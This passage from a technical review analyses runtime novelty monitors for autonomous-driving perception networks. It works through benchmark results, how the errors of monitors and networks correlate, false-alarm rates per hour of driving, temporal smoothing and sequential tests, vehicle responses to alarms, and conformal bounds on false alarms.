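| Closest 25% | 49.38 / 65.19 | 50.52 / 66.42 | 38.36 / 54.02 |

Mean IoU rises at every step for all three networks, so the novelty score is somewhat related to errors. The improvement is modest, though, given that it requires discarding three quarters of the images. Mean accuracy rises less, and between the last two steps it falls slightly for ResNet-101 and MobileNetV3. A class's IoU can rise while its accuracy stays the same if the network mislabels fewer other pixels as that class. For example, if a class has 100 pixels and the network labels 65 of them correctly, accuracy is 65%. If the network also mislabels 40 other pixels as that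 class, the IoU is 65/140, or 46%. With 30 mislabeled pixels, it is 65/130, or 50%.

The choice of network mattered more than familiarity. MobileNetV3 scored lower on the most familiar quarter of the images (38.36) than ResNet-50 did on all of them (43.58). The monitor can't detect that difference between networks.

At the threshold that accepts 95% of Cityscapes images, this monitor flagged practically every Indian image, including those in the closest quarter. The experiment therefore shows that the score can rank unfamiliar images, but not that the usual alarm separates good segmentations from bad ones. The closest images may also contain fewer of the objects that the networks segment poorly, which could explain some of the gain.

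The most important missing comparison is with the network's own uncertainty. Keser and colleagues could have averaged the entropy of the class probabilities over each image, discarded the most uncertain images and compared the results. Entropy was poor at detecting unfamiliar images in their benchmark, but it might be much better at finding badly segmented ones. Elhafsi and colleagues' test gives some support for this, since a measure of their object detector's uncertainty flagged far more of the detector's mistakes than their language monitor did. It would also be easier to interpret the table if images were discarded at random many times, to show how much the scores vary by chance, and if those with the worst segmentations were discarded, to show the largest gain that any monitor could achieve.

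### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should test monitors on their ability to reject wrong predictions, whether or not the input is unfamiliar. One of their reasons is that there is no exact boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They tested a ResNet-34 classifier on brightened versions of the small photographs in CIFAR-10. It classified 94% of the originals correctly, 80% at a brightness factor of 2, 55% at 3 and 38% at 4. If the images at factor 2 count as unfamiliar, a monitor scores well by rejecting all of them, although the classifier gets four out of five right. Checking the predictions against the labels avoids the arbitrary choice of which images count as unfamiliar.

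The researchers also simulated a perfect novelty detector for 27 unfamiliar datasets and two networks, using the known origin of each image. When the unfamiliar images showed unknown classes, the perfect detector caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median test. The remaining errors were on familiar images. The detector caught an even smaller share when the unfamiliar images had altered brightness or blur, or changes designed to fool the network.

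The share of failures caught could be much lower still on the road, because it depends on how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose a network fails on 2% of familiar images and 50% of unfamiliar ones. In a test with 1,000 of each, it fails on 20 familiar images and 500 unfamiliar ones, so a perfect novelty detector catches 500 of 520 failures, or 96%. If only 1% of 100,000 images from a drive are unfamiliar, the network fails on 1,980 familiar images and 500 unfamiliar ones, and the same detector catches about 20% of the failures.

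The best monitor can also depend on whether the task is to catch errors or to flag unfamiliar images. Guérin and colleagues compared six existing monitors, including Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of training images and flags anything outside them. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but had no similar lead in flagging unfamiliar images. The comparison used small classification datasets, so the result may not carry over to driving, but it is a reason to doubt that the monitor with the best detection scores in Keser and colleagues' benchmark would also catch the most segmentation errors.

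Guérin and colleagues' advice to leave images that the network misclassifies out of the reference set is easier to apply. When they removed these images from the training data before fitting Outside-the-Box, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, with no change in precision. A driving monitor's reference set could likewise leave out images that the perception network segments badly. This requires the network's results on the training images, but not access to its internals.

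I think their case is strong for comparing monitors, but I have some reservations about applying it to driving. A segmentation of a street is never entirely correct, so someone has to decide how bad it must be to count as an error. Mislabelling a cloud matters less than missing a child. The test also has to be repeated after every update to the network. A correct answer in an unfamiliar scene may also be luck. If a network has handled three foggy streets well and nobody has tested it on more, an alarm on the fourth seems reasonable even if the network turns out to be right.

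### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues propose using different monitors for different threats instead of choosing one standard. Their framework has three categories:

- Monitors of operating conditions check stated rules, often with data from other sensors. An example is whether the vehicle is where it is permitted to operate.
- Monitors of the training distribution compare the input with the training data, without using the network's features or outputs.
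- Monitors of model scope look for signs of error in the network's features or outputs. The model scope is the set of inputs that the network gets right.

Under this scheme, a foundation-model monitor belongs to the training-distribution category. GradNorm and the energy score belong to the model-scope category, even though they were proposed for detecting unfamiliar data.

Dario and colleagues built one monitor of each type for a small YOLOv5 network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The operating-conditions monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against a permitted approach path. The training-distribution monitor measured brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. The model-scope monitor checked whether the features behind each detected runway fell inside boxes drawn around the features of correct detections.

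The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. The first two columns of numbers below are percentages of all images, and the other columns are calculated from them.

| Monitors used | Errors caught | Correct predictions rejected | All images rejected | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% | 20.5% | 23% |
| Training distribution | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.1% | 20% |
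| Model scope | 4.0% | 6.6% | 10.6% | 20% |
| Conditions and distribution | 7.4% | 27.5% | 34.9% | 37% |
| Conditions and scope | 7.4% | 20.3% | 27.7% | 37% |
| Distribution and scope | 7.1% | 20.2% | 27.3% | 35% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 40.8% | 48% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because the gain from combining them nearly matches the sum of the separate gains. But the last two columns weaken that conclusion. Rejecting 20% of images at random would catch about 20% of the errors, and the operating-conditions and training-distribution monitors did barely better than chance. Only the model-scope monitor clearly beat chance, catching 20% of the errors while rejecting 11% of the images.

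If the three monitors caught errors independently at these rates, together they would catch $1 - 0.77 \cdot 0.80 \cdot 0.80 \approx 51\%$, slightly more than the 48% observed. If no two monitors caught the same errors, the total would be 63%. The observed overlap is therefore about what chance would produce, and the result doesn't show that each monitor detects a different kind of threat.

The differences were clearer when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. In the heaviest fog, the network erred on 29.3% of images. The training-distribution monitor caught nearly all of these errors, but it also rejected 94% of the images that the network had handled correctly. These false alarms match the light-fog case in the four-case table, but on a large scale. With medium "frosted blur", the network erred on 38.6% of images and the same monitor caught only 16% of the errors, presumably because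 the blur changed the monitor's four measurements too little. A foundation model might detect that blur, but it could also reject foggy images that the network handles correctly.

The model-scope monitor did worst under the heaviest noise. The network erred on 81.6% of those images, and the monitor caught only 6% of the errors while rejecting 46% of the correct predictions. This is probably because the monitor examines the features of detected runways, so it has no features to examine when the network detects no runway. The training-distribution monitor rejected every image, so it caught every error but also rejected every correct prediction.

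Dario and colleagues say that the monitors reject too many good predictions to be used in safety-critical systems. Their training-distribution monitor is also far simpler than a foundation model, so the results are a better test of the framework than of the approach Keser and colleagues propose.

### Monitoring the whole driving system

A perception error doesn't always lead to a driving failure, because the planner may still choose a safe path, and a car can crash even when every object was detected correctly. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) therefore trains a monitor to predict collisions from the messages inside Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. The monitor reads the detected objects, their predicted paths, the planned path and the control commands over five consecutive frames, then estimates the risk of a collision within three seconds.

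They tested it in the CARLA simulator on two kinds of situation, vehicles cutting in on a highway and crossing an intersection without protected turns. One alternative was an autoencoder that received the same messages but learned only from frames of collision-free drives. Its score was its reconstruction error, so it monitored the novelty of the system's internal state. The comparison is unusually direct because both methods had the same information and only one had learned what precedes a collision. AUROC here measures how well a method's scores separate frames shortly before a collision from safe ones.

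| Monitor | Highway: AUROC | Highway: dangerous frames caught | Intersection: AUROC | Intersection: dangerous frames caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.56 | 0% | 0.86 | 35% |
| Autoencoder (novelty) | 0.58 | 11% | 0.71 | 23% |
| EvoEye, initial training | 0.77 | 49% | 0.92 | 65% |
| EvoEye, after further training | 0.80 | 56% | 0.94 | 75% |

The shares of frames caught were measured at thresholds chosen to flag about 5% of safe frames. Further training used new simulated drives, chosen because the monitor had made prediction errors on them.

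Learning from failures clearly worked better than measuring novelty in this test. However, EvoEye was trained on collisions from the same two situations in which it was tested, and an autoencoder is not the strongest novelty method. The test also doesn't show how EvoEye would respond to kinds of failure absent from its training data, where a novelty monitor should be most useful.

EvoEye's warnings are also less precise than they first appear. With initial training, it gave at least one warning in all 25 highway drives that ended in a collision. However, its precision of 37.3% implies that it also gave a warning in 42 of the 50 safe drives. The median warning came 4.2 seconds before the collision, but the labels marked only the last three seconds as dangerous, so at least half of the successful warnings came on frames labelled safe. Cheng and colleagues regard such warnings as timely, but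 some could be false alarms that happened to precede a crash.

EvoEye is fast, taking only 2.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Its main weakness is that the messages contain only what the driving system has detected. If perception misses a crate on an otherwise clear road, no message describes the crate, and the planned path may look normal. A separate image encoder might still register it.

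### Does a separate encoder make separate mistakes?

An independent monitor with its own encoder needs no access to a supplier's proprietary network, and it can run beside several different networks without changes. It might also avoid those networks' errors, because it learned from different images and for a different task. That possibility needs to be tested.

Take a set of unfamiliar images. Let $p$ be the share on which the driving network fails, $q$ the share that the monitor misses, and $\rho$ the correlation between those two events. The share on which both happen is

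$$P(\text{both}) = pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

If the network fails on 10% of the images and the monitor misses 20%, this becomes $0.02 + 0.12\rho$:

| Correlation | Network fails and monitor misses the image | Share of the network's failures missed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.8% | 8% |
| 0 | 2.0% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 5.6% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 9.2% | 92% |

The monitor misses 20% of the images in every row, so its FPR95 could be the same in each. If its misses are independent of the network's failures, the monitor misses failures at the same rate as harmless images. A negative correlation would be better, because the monitor would then mostly miss images that the network can handle.

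Evidence from pairs of networks is discouraging. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters or CIFAR-10 photographs. Rottmann is also one of Keser's co-authors. When both networks used the same training images, their errors correlated at 0.71 on letters and about 0.73 on photographs. Using separate training images lowered the correlations to 0.58 and 0.65. Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference, although the new architecture only added one layer.

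The networks' errors coincided most where the networks were most confident. On the quarter of images with the lowest combined entropy, the correlation between their errors was at least 0.94, though confident errors are rare and some may come from wrong labels. Gottschalk and colleagues removed the correlation with a special training loss, but the networks became less accurate. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better but still didn't make their errors independent.

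Greater differences between models may help more. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) found that the errors of two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly with those of other kinds of model, such as random forests. The result is tentative because the models were trained on only 2,000 images and tested on 500. A frozen Grounding DINO encoder with a flow differs from a segmentation network far more than two small classifiers differ from each other.

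Both experiments also concern models that perform the same task, while a novelty monitor and a driving network perform different tasks. This difference matters even if they share a camera. Mud on the lens could make two object detectors miss the same pedestrian, but a novelty monitor may raise an alarm because the mud makes the image look unfamiliar. A small grey crate on grey asphalt is more worrying, since the low contrast could make the driving network miss it and leave the monitor's features almost unchanged.

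The filtering experiment doesn't measure this correlation, because it reports averages over groups of images. Keser and colleagues could estimate it from the same kind of data by counting how often a bad segmentation and a missed alarm occur on the same image. They would need a test set on which the monitor misses a fair number of images, such as scenes in light fog, because it misses almost none of the Indian images.

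It would be harder to argue that the monitor and the driving network fail independently if both used the same foundation model. Sharing an encoder could save a lot of computation, because one pass would serve both. But if that encoder gave a crate almost the same features as the road around it, the driving network could overlook the crate and the monitor would be unlikely to raise an alarm. Li, Sarna and Lin warn that wider reliance on common foundation models is likely to strengthen such correlations between failures.

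## How often would the alarm sound, and what should the vehicle do?

A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 36,000 an hour, and on most drives nearly all of them are familiar. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar frames raises about 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds. This is hard to see in benchmark figures because unfamiliar images often make up about half of the test set.

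### From benchmark figures to road figures

Let $\pi$ be the base rate (the share of frames that are unfamiliar), $d$ the share of unfamiliar frames that the monitor flags, and $f$ the false alarm rate. The monitor's precision, counted here in frames instead of pixels, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

The best monitor in the benchmark by Keser and colleagues caught 84% of the Lost and Found images at a false alarm rate of 5%. Suppose a vehicle processes 36,000 frames an hour and one in 1,000 is unfamiliar. At those rates, the monitor would flag about 30 of the 36 unfamiliar frames and 1,798 of the 35,964 familiar ones, so only about 1.7% of its flags would be correct.

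The base rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption. At one in 100 the precision would be 15%, and at one in 10,000 it would be 0.17%. The base rate depends on the reference set as well as the road. If the reference set is Cityscapes, nearly every frame of a drive on a snowy night is unfamiliar, so nearly every alarm is correct, but most are redundant because the same conditions trigger them.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the alarm to miss more unfamiliar frames. The benchmark reports the detection rate only at a 5% false alarm rate, so the other rows of this table are extrapolations. They assume that the scores of familiar frames and of unfamiliar frames each follow a normal distribution, with the distance between the two distributions and their spread set to match the published detection rate of 84% and AUROC of 0.95 for Lost and Found.

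| False alarm rate | Unfamiliar frames caught | False flags per hour | Correct flags per hour | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 1,798 | 30 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 74% | 360 | 27 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 59% | 36 | 21 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 46% | 4 | 17 | 82% |

The lower rows are rough guesses. If both curves had the same spread, which fits the AUROC slightly less well, the monitor would catch 33% of unfamiliar frames at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, instead of 59%. The 500 Cityscapes validation images are too few to show which figure is closer, since 0.1% of 500 is half an image. Even if none of the 500 exceeded the threshold, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or more than 200 frames an hour.

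Frame counts also ignore how the frames cluster. The 36 unfamiliar frames could all show a single crate that is in view for 3.6 seconds, and one alarm during that time might be enough. The false alarms probably cluster too, for example while the car passes an odd building.

### Where the threshold comes from

An engineer can set the threshold at a quantile of the monitor's scores for familiar images. For example, the engineer scores 500 such images that weren't used to fit the monitor, sorts the scores, and puts the threshold between the 475th and 476th, so that it flags 25 of the images, or 5%. With only 500 images, the true false alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 7%, or roughly 1,100 to 2,500 frames an hour. That range assumes the car will drive on streets like those in the images.

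An early version of Keser and colleagues' paper sets the threshold differently, "using few ID and OOD samples" (a few familiar and unfamiliar images). The published version omits that sentence. The benchmark's FPR95 figures don't depend on this method, but it matters for a monitor in a car because one of the main arguments for this kind of monitor is that it needs no examples of anomalies in advance.

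Suppose that familiar scores centre on 0 with a spread of 1, dense fog scores about 8, and road hazards centre on 3.5 with a spread of 1.9. An engineer whose only unfamiliar examples show dense fog might put the threshold at 4, halfway between the familiar and fog scores. That would catch nearly all of the fog with almost no false alarms, but only about 40% of the hazards. The encoder and the flow would still have learned nothing from anomalies, but whether an alarm sounded would depend on which anomalies the engineer had. Keser and colleagues criticise other methods for this kind of dependence.

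### Combining successive frames

A persistence rule raises an alarm only if the monitor flags at least $m$ of the last $n$ frames. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests such rules on a monitor that checks whether a driving model's planned path is consistent with its written reasoning. If $\hat y_t$ is 1 for a flagged frame and 0 otherwise, the rule is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \hat y_{t-i} \ge m$$

A variant weights the last five frames, giving less weight to older ones, and raises an alarm when flagged frames make up at least half of the total weight.

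If frames are independent, a persistence rule that requires at least three of five frames to exceed the threshold seems to improve both the false alarm rate and the detection rate. With a false alarm rate of 5% per frame, the chance that five familiar frames meet this requirement is about 0.12%, which reduces 1,800 false alarms an hour to about 42. With 84% detection per frame, the chance that five unfamiliar frames meet it is 97%.

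But neighbouring frames are not independent. At 50 km/h a car moves only 1.4 metres between frames, so whatever made one image look odd is usually still in the next. Suppose that, of the 5% of familiar frames that are flagged, 4 percentage points come from things that stay in view, such as an unusual façade, and 1 point from random flicker. The rule removes nearly all of the flicker but leaves about 1,440 flagged frames an hour. Misses persist as well. A grey crate on grey asphalt may score low in every frame, and many of the misses probably occur when the crate is small and far away, which is when a warning would be most useful.

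A moving average of the scores has the same limitation. If each score has variance $\sigma^2$ and every two scores in the window have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

For ten frames with a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the average is $0.91\,\sigma^2$, compared with $0.1\,\sigma^2$ for ten independent frames. The ten correlated frames therefore reduce the variance only as much as about 1.1 independent frames would.

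How much smoothing helps depends on how much of the error is flicker. *LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used two thresholds. An alarm starts only when the estimated risk rises above the higher one and ends only when it falls below the lower one, so a score hovering between them doesn't switch the alarm on or off. In 30 minutes of normal simulated driving at ten frames a second, using two thresholds cut the share of frames with a false alarm from 8.29% (about 1,490 frames) to 0.98% (176 frames). LSRE is a classifier trained to recognise specific situations, such as an approaching ambulance or a stopped school bus, so a novelty monitor might benefit less.

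The gain was much smaller in *TRIM* (2026), which monitors a 3D object detector through statistics of its internal activations. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the cases it should flag, using eight frames instead of one reduced the false alarm rate from 83% to 77%. AUROC varied by only 0.005 between windows of two and eight frames.

### Sequential tests

A sequential test accumulates evidence until there is enough to act on. The best-known one, CUSUM, gives each frame a value $\ell_t$, the logarithm of how much more probable its score is if the scene is unfamiliar than if it is familiar. It keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

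$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ell_t)$$

If the values are −1, −0.5, 2, −1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, the total goes 0, 0, 2, 1, 2.5, 4.5 and 7. With an alarm level of 5, the isolated peak in the third frame doesn't trigger the alarm, and the alarm sounds in the seventh frame. Resetting the total to zero after an alarm lets the test detect another change on the same drive, as *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes.

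The false alarm rate of a sequential test is given as the average time between false alarms, which is easier to relate to driving than a rate per frame. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applied CUSUM to errors in predicting the paths of other road users. It compared three versions of the test at the same average time between false alarms and found detection delays of 3, 5 and 8 samples. A better model of the scores can therefore shorten the delay without more false alarms.

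Adding up the values assumes that each frame brings new evidence. An odd façade that adds 0.5 in each of 20 frames brings the total to 10, although the car has seen only one odd thing. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) raises a related problem: classical tests assume that noise is known or doesn't change over time, which doesn't hold in city traffic. The 2025 work on driving modes addresses this by adapting the alarm level to the current mode, which gave shorter delays than a single level at the same or lower false alarm rates.

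### Temporal logic over embeddings

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal language for conditions about order, such as "first A, then B", which persistence rules and running totals can't express. The language's basic statement is that the current image's feature vector lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of at least one target vector taken from example images. Operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" combine these statements over time.

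In the worked example, the rule requires a robot's camera to always show an object that the robot has not grasped. Over four frames, the distances to the nearest target are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and $\epsilon$ is 0.409. Subtracting each distance from $\epsilon$ gives margins of about 0.08, 0.04, 0.01 and −0.02. The margin of an "always" rule is the smallest of these, which is negative, so the rule fails in the fourth frame, when the robot grasps the object. The shrinking margin gives some warning that the limit is near.

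If the targets were a driving monitor's reference set, the distance would be the nearest-neighbour score with $k = 1$, and the rule "always familiar" would be an ordinary novelty alarm. This alarm would be impractical, because one unfamiliar frame would make the rule false for the rest of the drive unless the monitor restarted. The language is more useful for sequences that engineers can describe in advance, but it requires example images of each step, which nobody has for an unknown hazard.

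Kapoor and colleagues set the threshold $\epsilon$ either by conformal calibration, which aims to guarantee a chosen detection rate, or by maximising F1 on labelled frames. The F1 threshold depends on how common positive frames are, so one tuned on a balanced set would raise far too many alarms if only one frame in 1,000 were positive. They tested the method on simulated navigation and on robot arms, not on roads. It identified the correct order of steps in four of five real robot-arm recordings. It failed where different steps had similar feature vectors, which could be a common problem on streets.

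*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) tested a related approach on real driving data from Waymo. Its rules refer only to the past, which suits a monitor that has to decide immediately, and engineers can change the rules within a given family without retraining. The monitor estimates safety-relevant quantities from images, so it checks stated conditions rather than measuring novelty.

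### Delay in metres and speed on the vehicle's computer

At 50 km/h a car travels 13.9 metres a second. If an alarm requires three flagged frames, then at ten frames a second it sounds at least 0.2 seconds after the first one, by which time the car has travelled 2.8 metres. During CUSUM delays of three to eight samples, the car would travel 4 to 11 metres at the same frame rate. If the alarm requires ten flagged frames, the car travels at least 12.5 metres before it sounds, almost as much as the 14 metres needed to stop under hard braking at 7 m/s². At 130 km/h, the car travels 2.6 times as far during each delay.

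The encoder adds its own delay. Keser and colleagues measured these speeds on an Nvidia A40, a graphics card for data centres, starting from full-size Cityscapes images:

| Encoder | Images per second | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 | 63.7 | 16 ms |
| CLIP RN101 | 63.3 | 16 ms |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 35.3 | 28 ms |
| Grounding DINO SwinT | 26.7 | 37 ms |
| Grounding DINO SwinB | 16.3 | 61 ms |

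Some of these speeds can't have been measured on full-resolution images. DINOv2's largest encoder has about 1.1 billion parameters, so processing the 10,658 patches of a full-size image takes at least 23 trillion operations. Doing that 35 times a second would require over 800 trillion operations a second, several times what an A40 can do at 16-bit precision. The program almost certainly shrank the images before encoding them. CLIP's RN50 and RN101 ran at nearly the same speed although RN101 has twice as many layers, which suggests that preparing the image took much of the time. The DINOv2 models would therefore probably be much slower at full resolution, which an engineer might want for catching small hazards.

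The best monitor uses SwinB, the slowest of the 19 encoders. It processes 16 images a second, which is fast enough for a camera that takes ten. But that leaves only 39 of every 100 milliseconds spare, on a graphics card that a car wouldn't carry. An in-vehicle computer has much less power and cooling, and must run the perception network and the planner at the same time. If SwinB ran four times slower there, it would process four images a second. The wait for a third flagged frame would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, and with another quarter of a second to process that frame, the car would travel about 10 metres before the alarm. The longest processing times also matter more than the average, because results must reach the planner by a fixed deadline.

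Keser and colleagues suggest processing every $n$th frame or shrinking the images further. Processing every fifth frame reduces false flags from 1,800 an hour to 360, but precision stays at 1.7% and a persistence rule takes five times as long to trigger. Shrinking the images hides small hazards and changes the feature vectors. Storing the encoder's weights with fewer bits also changes the vectors. After either change, engineers would have to recompute the reference vectors, refit the score and reset the threshold, and they couldn't assume that the benchmark results still hold.

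### What the vehicle can do about an alarm

At a precision of 1.7%, the vehicle responds needlessly about 60 times for every warranted response. Emergency braking therefore cannot be triggered by single frames, because braking that hard is dangerous with traffic behind. A milder response is acceptable at a higher rate of false alarms.

Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, describe a design with a whole range of responses. One monitor looks for scenes unlike the training data, using autoencoders or generative adversarial networks instead of a foundation model. Another compares the objects that several perception networks report near the car's path. When a monitor raises an alarm, the vehicle can do the following:

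- It can switch perception. A second program without AI groups laser-scanner points into clusters and classifies them by size and shape, with rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians.
- It can keep driving with restrictions, such as a lower top speed.
- It can stop, either in a controlled way or as an emergency.
- It can alert a remote operator, who can change the driving mode, stop the vehicle or steer it from a distance.
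- It records the sensor data for later training.

In parking-lot tests on a Volkswagen ID.3, the novelty monitor raised an alarm and triggered an emergency stop when a person lay in the car's path. In a separate test, the camera network identified a poster of a car on a box as a truck while the laser network reported no vehicle, and the car stopped because the two disagreed. The second result is encouraging because a novelty monitor might miss a familiar object in the wrong place.

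However, the tests were qualitative, with no false alarm rates, and Aslam and colleagues state that the switch to the second program was "not yet validated". The second program would have difficulty with the person on the ground, since a lying person doesn't look much like an upright cylinder. The car might still avoid the cluster if it treats every object of that size as an obstacle, but then classifying the objects adds little.

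Slowing down is probably the most useful immediate response. Braking to a stop at 7 m/s² takes 5 metres from 30 km/h, compared with 14 metres from 50 km/h, and a slower car also travels less distance during any later delay. But a car that slowed at every flag would brake every two seconds, so the monitor first needs a much higher threshold or a rule that a flag must persist before the car responds.

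Handing over to a person takes time and attention. If a driver needs five seconds to take over, a car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres, so it must be able to cope by itself for that long. A remote operator can look after several cars only if alarms are infrequent. Even at ten false alarms per car per hour, each taking two minutes, one operator could handle only three cars.

Consulting a slower model, such as one that reasons about the scene in text, has a similar problem. The cloud-based vision-language model in the LSRE test took a median of 2.9 seconds to answer, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 41 metres, and 5% of answers took more than 3.7 seconds. Answering the 1,828 flags from each hour of driving one after another would take nearly an hour and a half, so the vehicle would have to group flags into events and send one image per event.

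False alarms do the least harm when the response is to record the flagged frames. A person who checks the flagged frames from one hour finds about 30 unfamiliar ones among 1,828, while checking all 36,000 frames would turn up 36. Unfamiliar scenes are 17 times as common in the flagged frames as in the whole drive. Aslam and colleagues put their sensors' output at 33 gigabytes per kilometre, so keeping only 5% of it would also save a great deal of storage. However, frames the monitor misses are not saved, so retraining on the saved frames won't fix those blind spots.

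Whether any of these responses makes driving safer is mostly untested. *LSRE* leaves fallback behaviour to future work, and *Drive the Thoughts* notes that its results measure only whether alarms agree with human labels. A test in which the monitor's alarms trigger the vehicle's response would have to count both the crashes avoided and those caused by needless braking.

### Updating the reference set

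A reference set goes out of date when the perception network learns from new images. If engineers retrain the network on snow but don't update the reference set, the monitor will keep raising alarms in snow that the network can now handle. Adding snow images to the reference set without retraining the network is more dangerous, because it silences the alarm in scenes the network may not be able to handle.

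In the second part of their parking-lot test, Aslam and colleagues retrained the system on the recorded scene. The perception network then recognised the person on the ground as a pedestrian, and there was no alarm or emergency stop. They present this as the system improving over time, which is reasonable if the network now recognises people lying on other roads, in other clothes and at night, but one repeated scene can't show that. If the network had learned only this scene while the monitor had learned to accept anyone lying on the ground, the car would no longer raise an alarm for a hazard it still couldn't recognise elsewhere.

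How quickly a hazard becomes familiar depends on the score. With nearest neighbours, a single encounter can make a hazard familiar even at $k = 50$, because five seconds of video at ten frames a second adds 50 nearly identical images. Adding 50 images to 2,975 would hardly change the average similarity. A retrained flow could change in ways that are hard to predict.

Automatic updating can also make the reference set drift. Suppose a monitor accepts any frame within a distance of 0.3 of a stored vector, then adds that frame to the set. It could accept slightly hazy streets, then hazier ones, then fog. After five steps, it could accept an image almost 1.4 away from the nearest original image. Adding every drive that ended without a crash is little better, since the car may have been lucky.

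A more careful procedure would treat the network and its reference set as one version and change them together:

1. A person labels the recorded scenes and removes near-duplicate frames.
2. Engineers retrain the network and test it on similar scenes from other places, which they have kept out of training.
3. Only if the network passes do they add the new training images to the reference set.
4. They refit the score and set the threshold again on familiar images from separate drives.
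5. They rerun the monitor on a fixed collection of hazards that they never add to the reference set. If one of them no longer raises an alarm, they check that the network handles it before releasing the update.

Ordinary scenes that caused false alarms, such as the odd façade, can go through the same process. Adding them should make the alarm sound less often, but images with similar features will then also count as familiar. If the monitor gives the whole image a single score, it might miss a crate in front of that façade.

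## What can such a monitor guarantee, and what can it not?

An engineer can guarantee a limit on how often a novelty monitor flags familiar images, whichever encoder and score it uses. The guarantee requires a set of familiar images not used to fit the monitor, and road frames that come from the same source as those images. The engineer cannot guarantee a similar limit on how often the monitor misses unfamiliar scenes, because that would require knowing something about those scenes in advance.

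### A bound on false alarms

The method comes from conformal prediction, a family of techniques that turn held-out examples into statistical guarantees. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, apply it to outlier detection. Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the novelty scores of $n$ familiar calibration images and $s$ the score of a new frame. The conformal p-value is

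$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

where the count covers the calibration images that score at least as novel as the new frame. A low p-value means that few of them do. Suppose ten calibration images have scores between 0.10 and 0.35, except for one at 0.60. A new frame at 0.40 gets $p = 2/11 \approx 0.18$. A frame at 0.70 gets $1/11 \approx 0.09$, the lowest value possible with ten images.

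The bound requires the images to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the $n$ calibration images and the new frame is equally probable. If the new frame is familiar and exchangeable with the others, its score is equally likely to be the highest of the $n+1$, the second highest, and so on down. The numerator of $p$ is the frame's rank from the top, so without ties the probability that $p$ is at most $k/(n+1)$ is exactly $k/(n+1)$. Ties only raise the p-values. For any chosen level $\alpha$,

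$$P(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha$$

A monitor that flags frames with $p \le \alpha$ therefore raises false alarms on at most a share $\alpha$ of familiar frames, on average.

The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the encoder. A monitor that gave each image a random score would satisfy the same bound, but would flag only a share $\alpha$ of the unfamiliar images.

The number of calibration images limits how strict the bound can be. With 500 images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, so a monitor that flags only frames at that value can average up to about 72 false alarms an hour at ten frames a second. Lowering the bound to one an hour requires a smallest p-value of 1/36,000, and therefore 35,999 calibration images. These bounds on the average hold even if the frames within an hour resemble one another, provided that each frame on its own is exchangeable with the calibration images.

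### One calibration set for a whole fleet

The bound also averages over the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn, whereas a manufacturer has only one. If the calibration images are independent and scores have no ties, the true false alarm rate for one fixed set follows a Beta distribution, with parameters $\ell$ and $n + 1 - \ell$, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. At the smallest p-value $\ell$ is 1, and the formula becomes simple:

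$$P(\text{true rate} > x) = (1-x)^n$$

With 500 images, the average is 72 false alarms an hour, but there is a 5% chance that the true rate is more than three times that. With 35,999 images, there is a 5% chance that the true rate is more than three false alarms an hour.

Bates and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee by raising the p-values enough that all of them are valid for, say, 90% of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration images, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. The monitor then detects fewer unfamiliar images at the same nominal level.

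Sharing one calibration set can also raise the false alarm rate when a monitor combines evidence over many frames. If the calibration images happen to have low scores, every new frame looks more novel than it should. Fisher's method is a standard way to combine p-values to test whether a batch contains anything unfamiliar. Bates and colleagues show that when the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%. An hour of driving has 72 times as many frames as a calibration set of 500 images, and at that ratio their formula gives a false alarm rate of about 42%, even if the frames are independent. They derive a correction, and a running total of evidence from conformal p-values would probably need one too.

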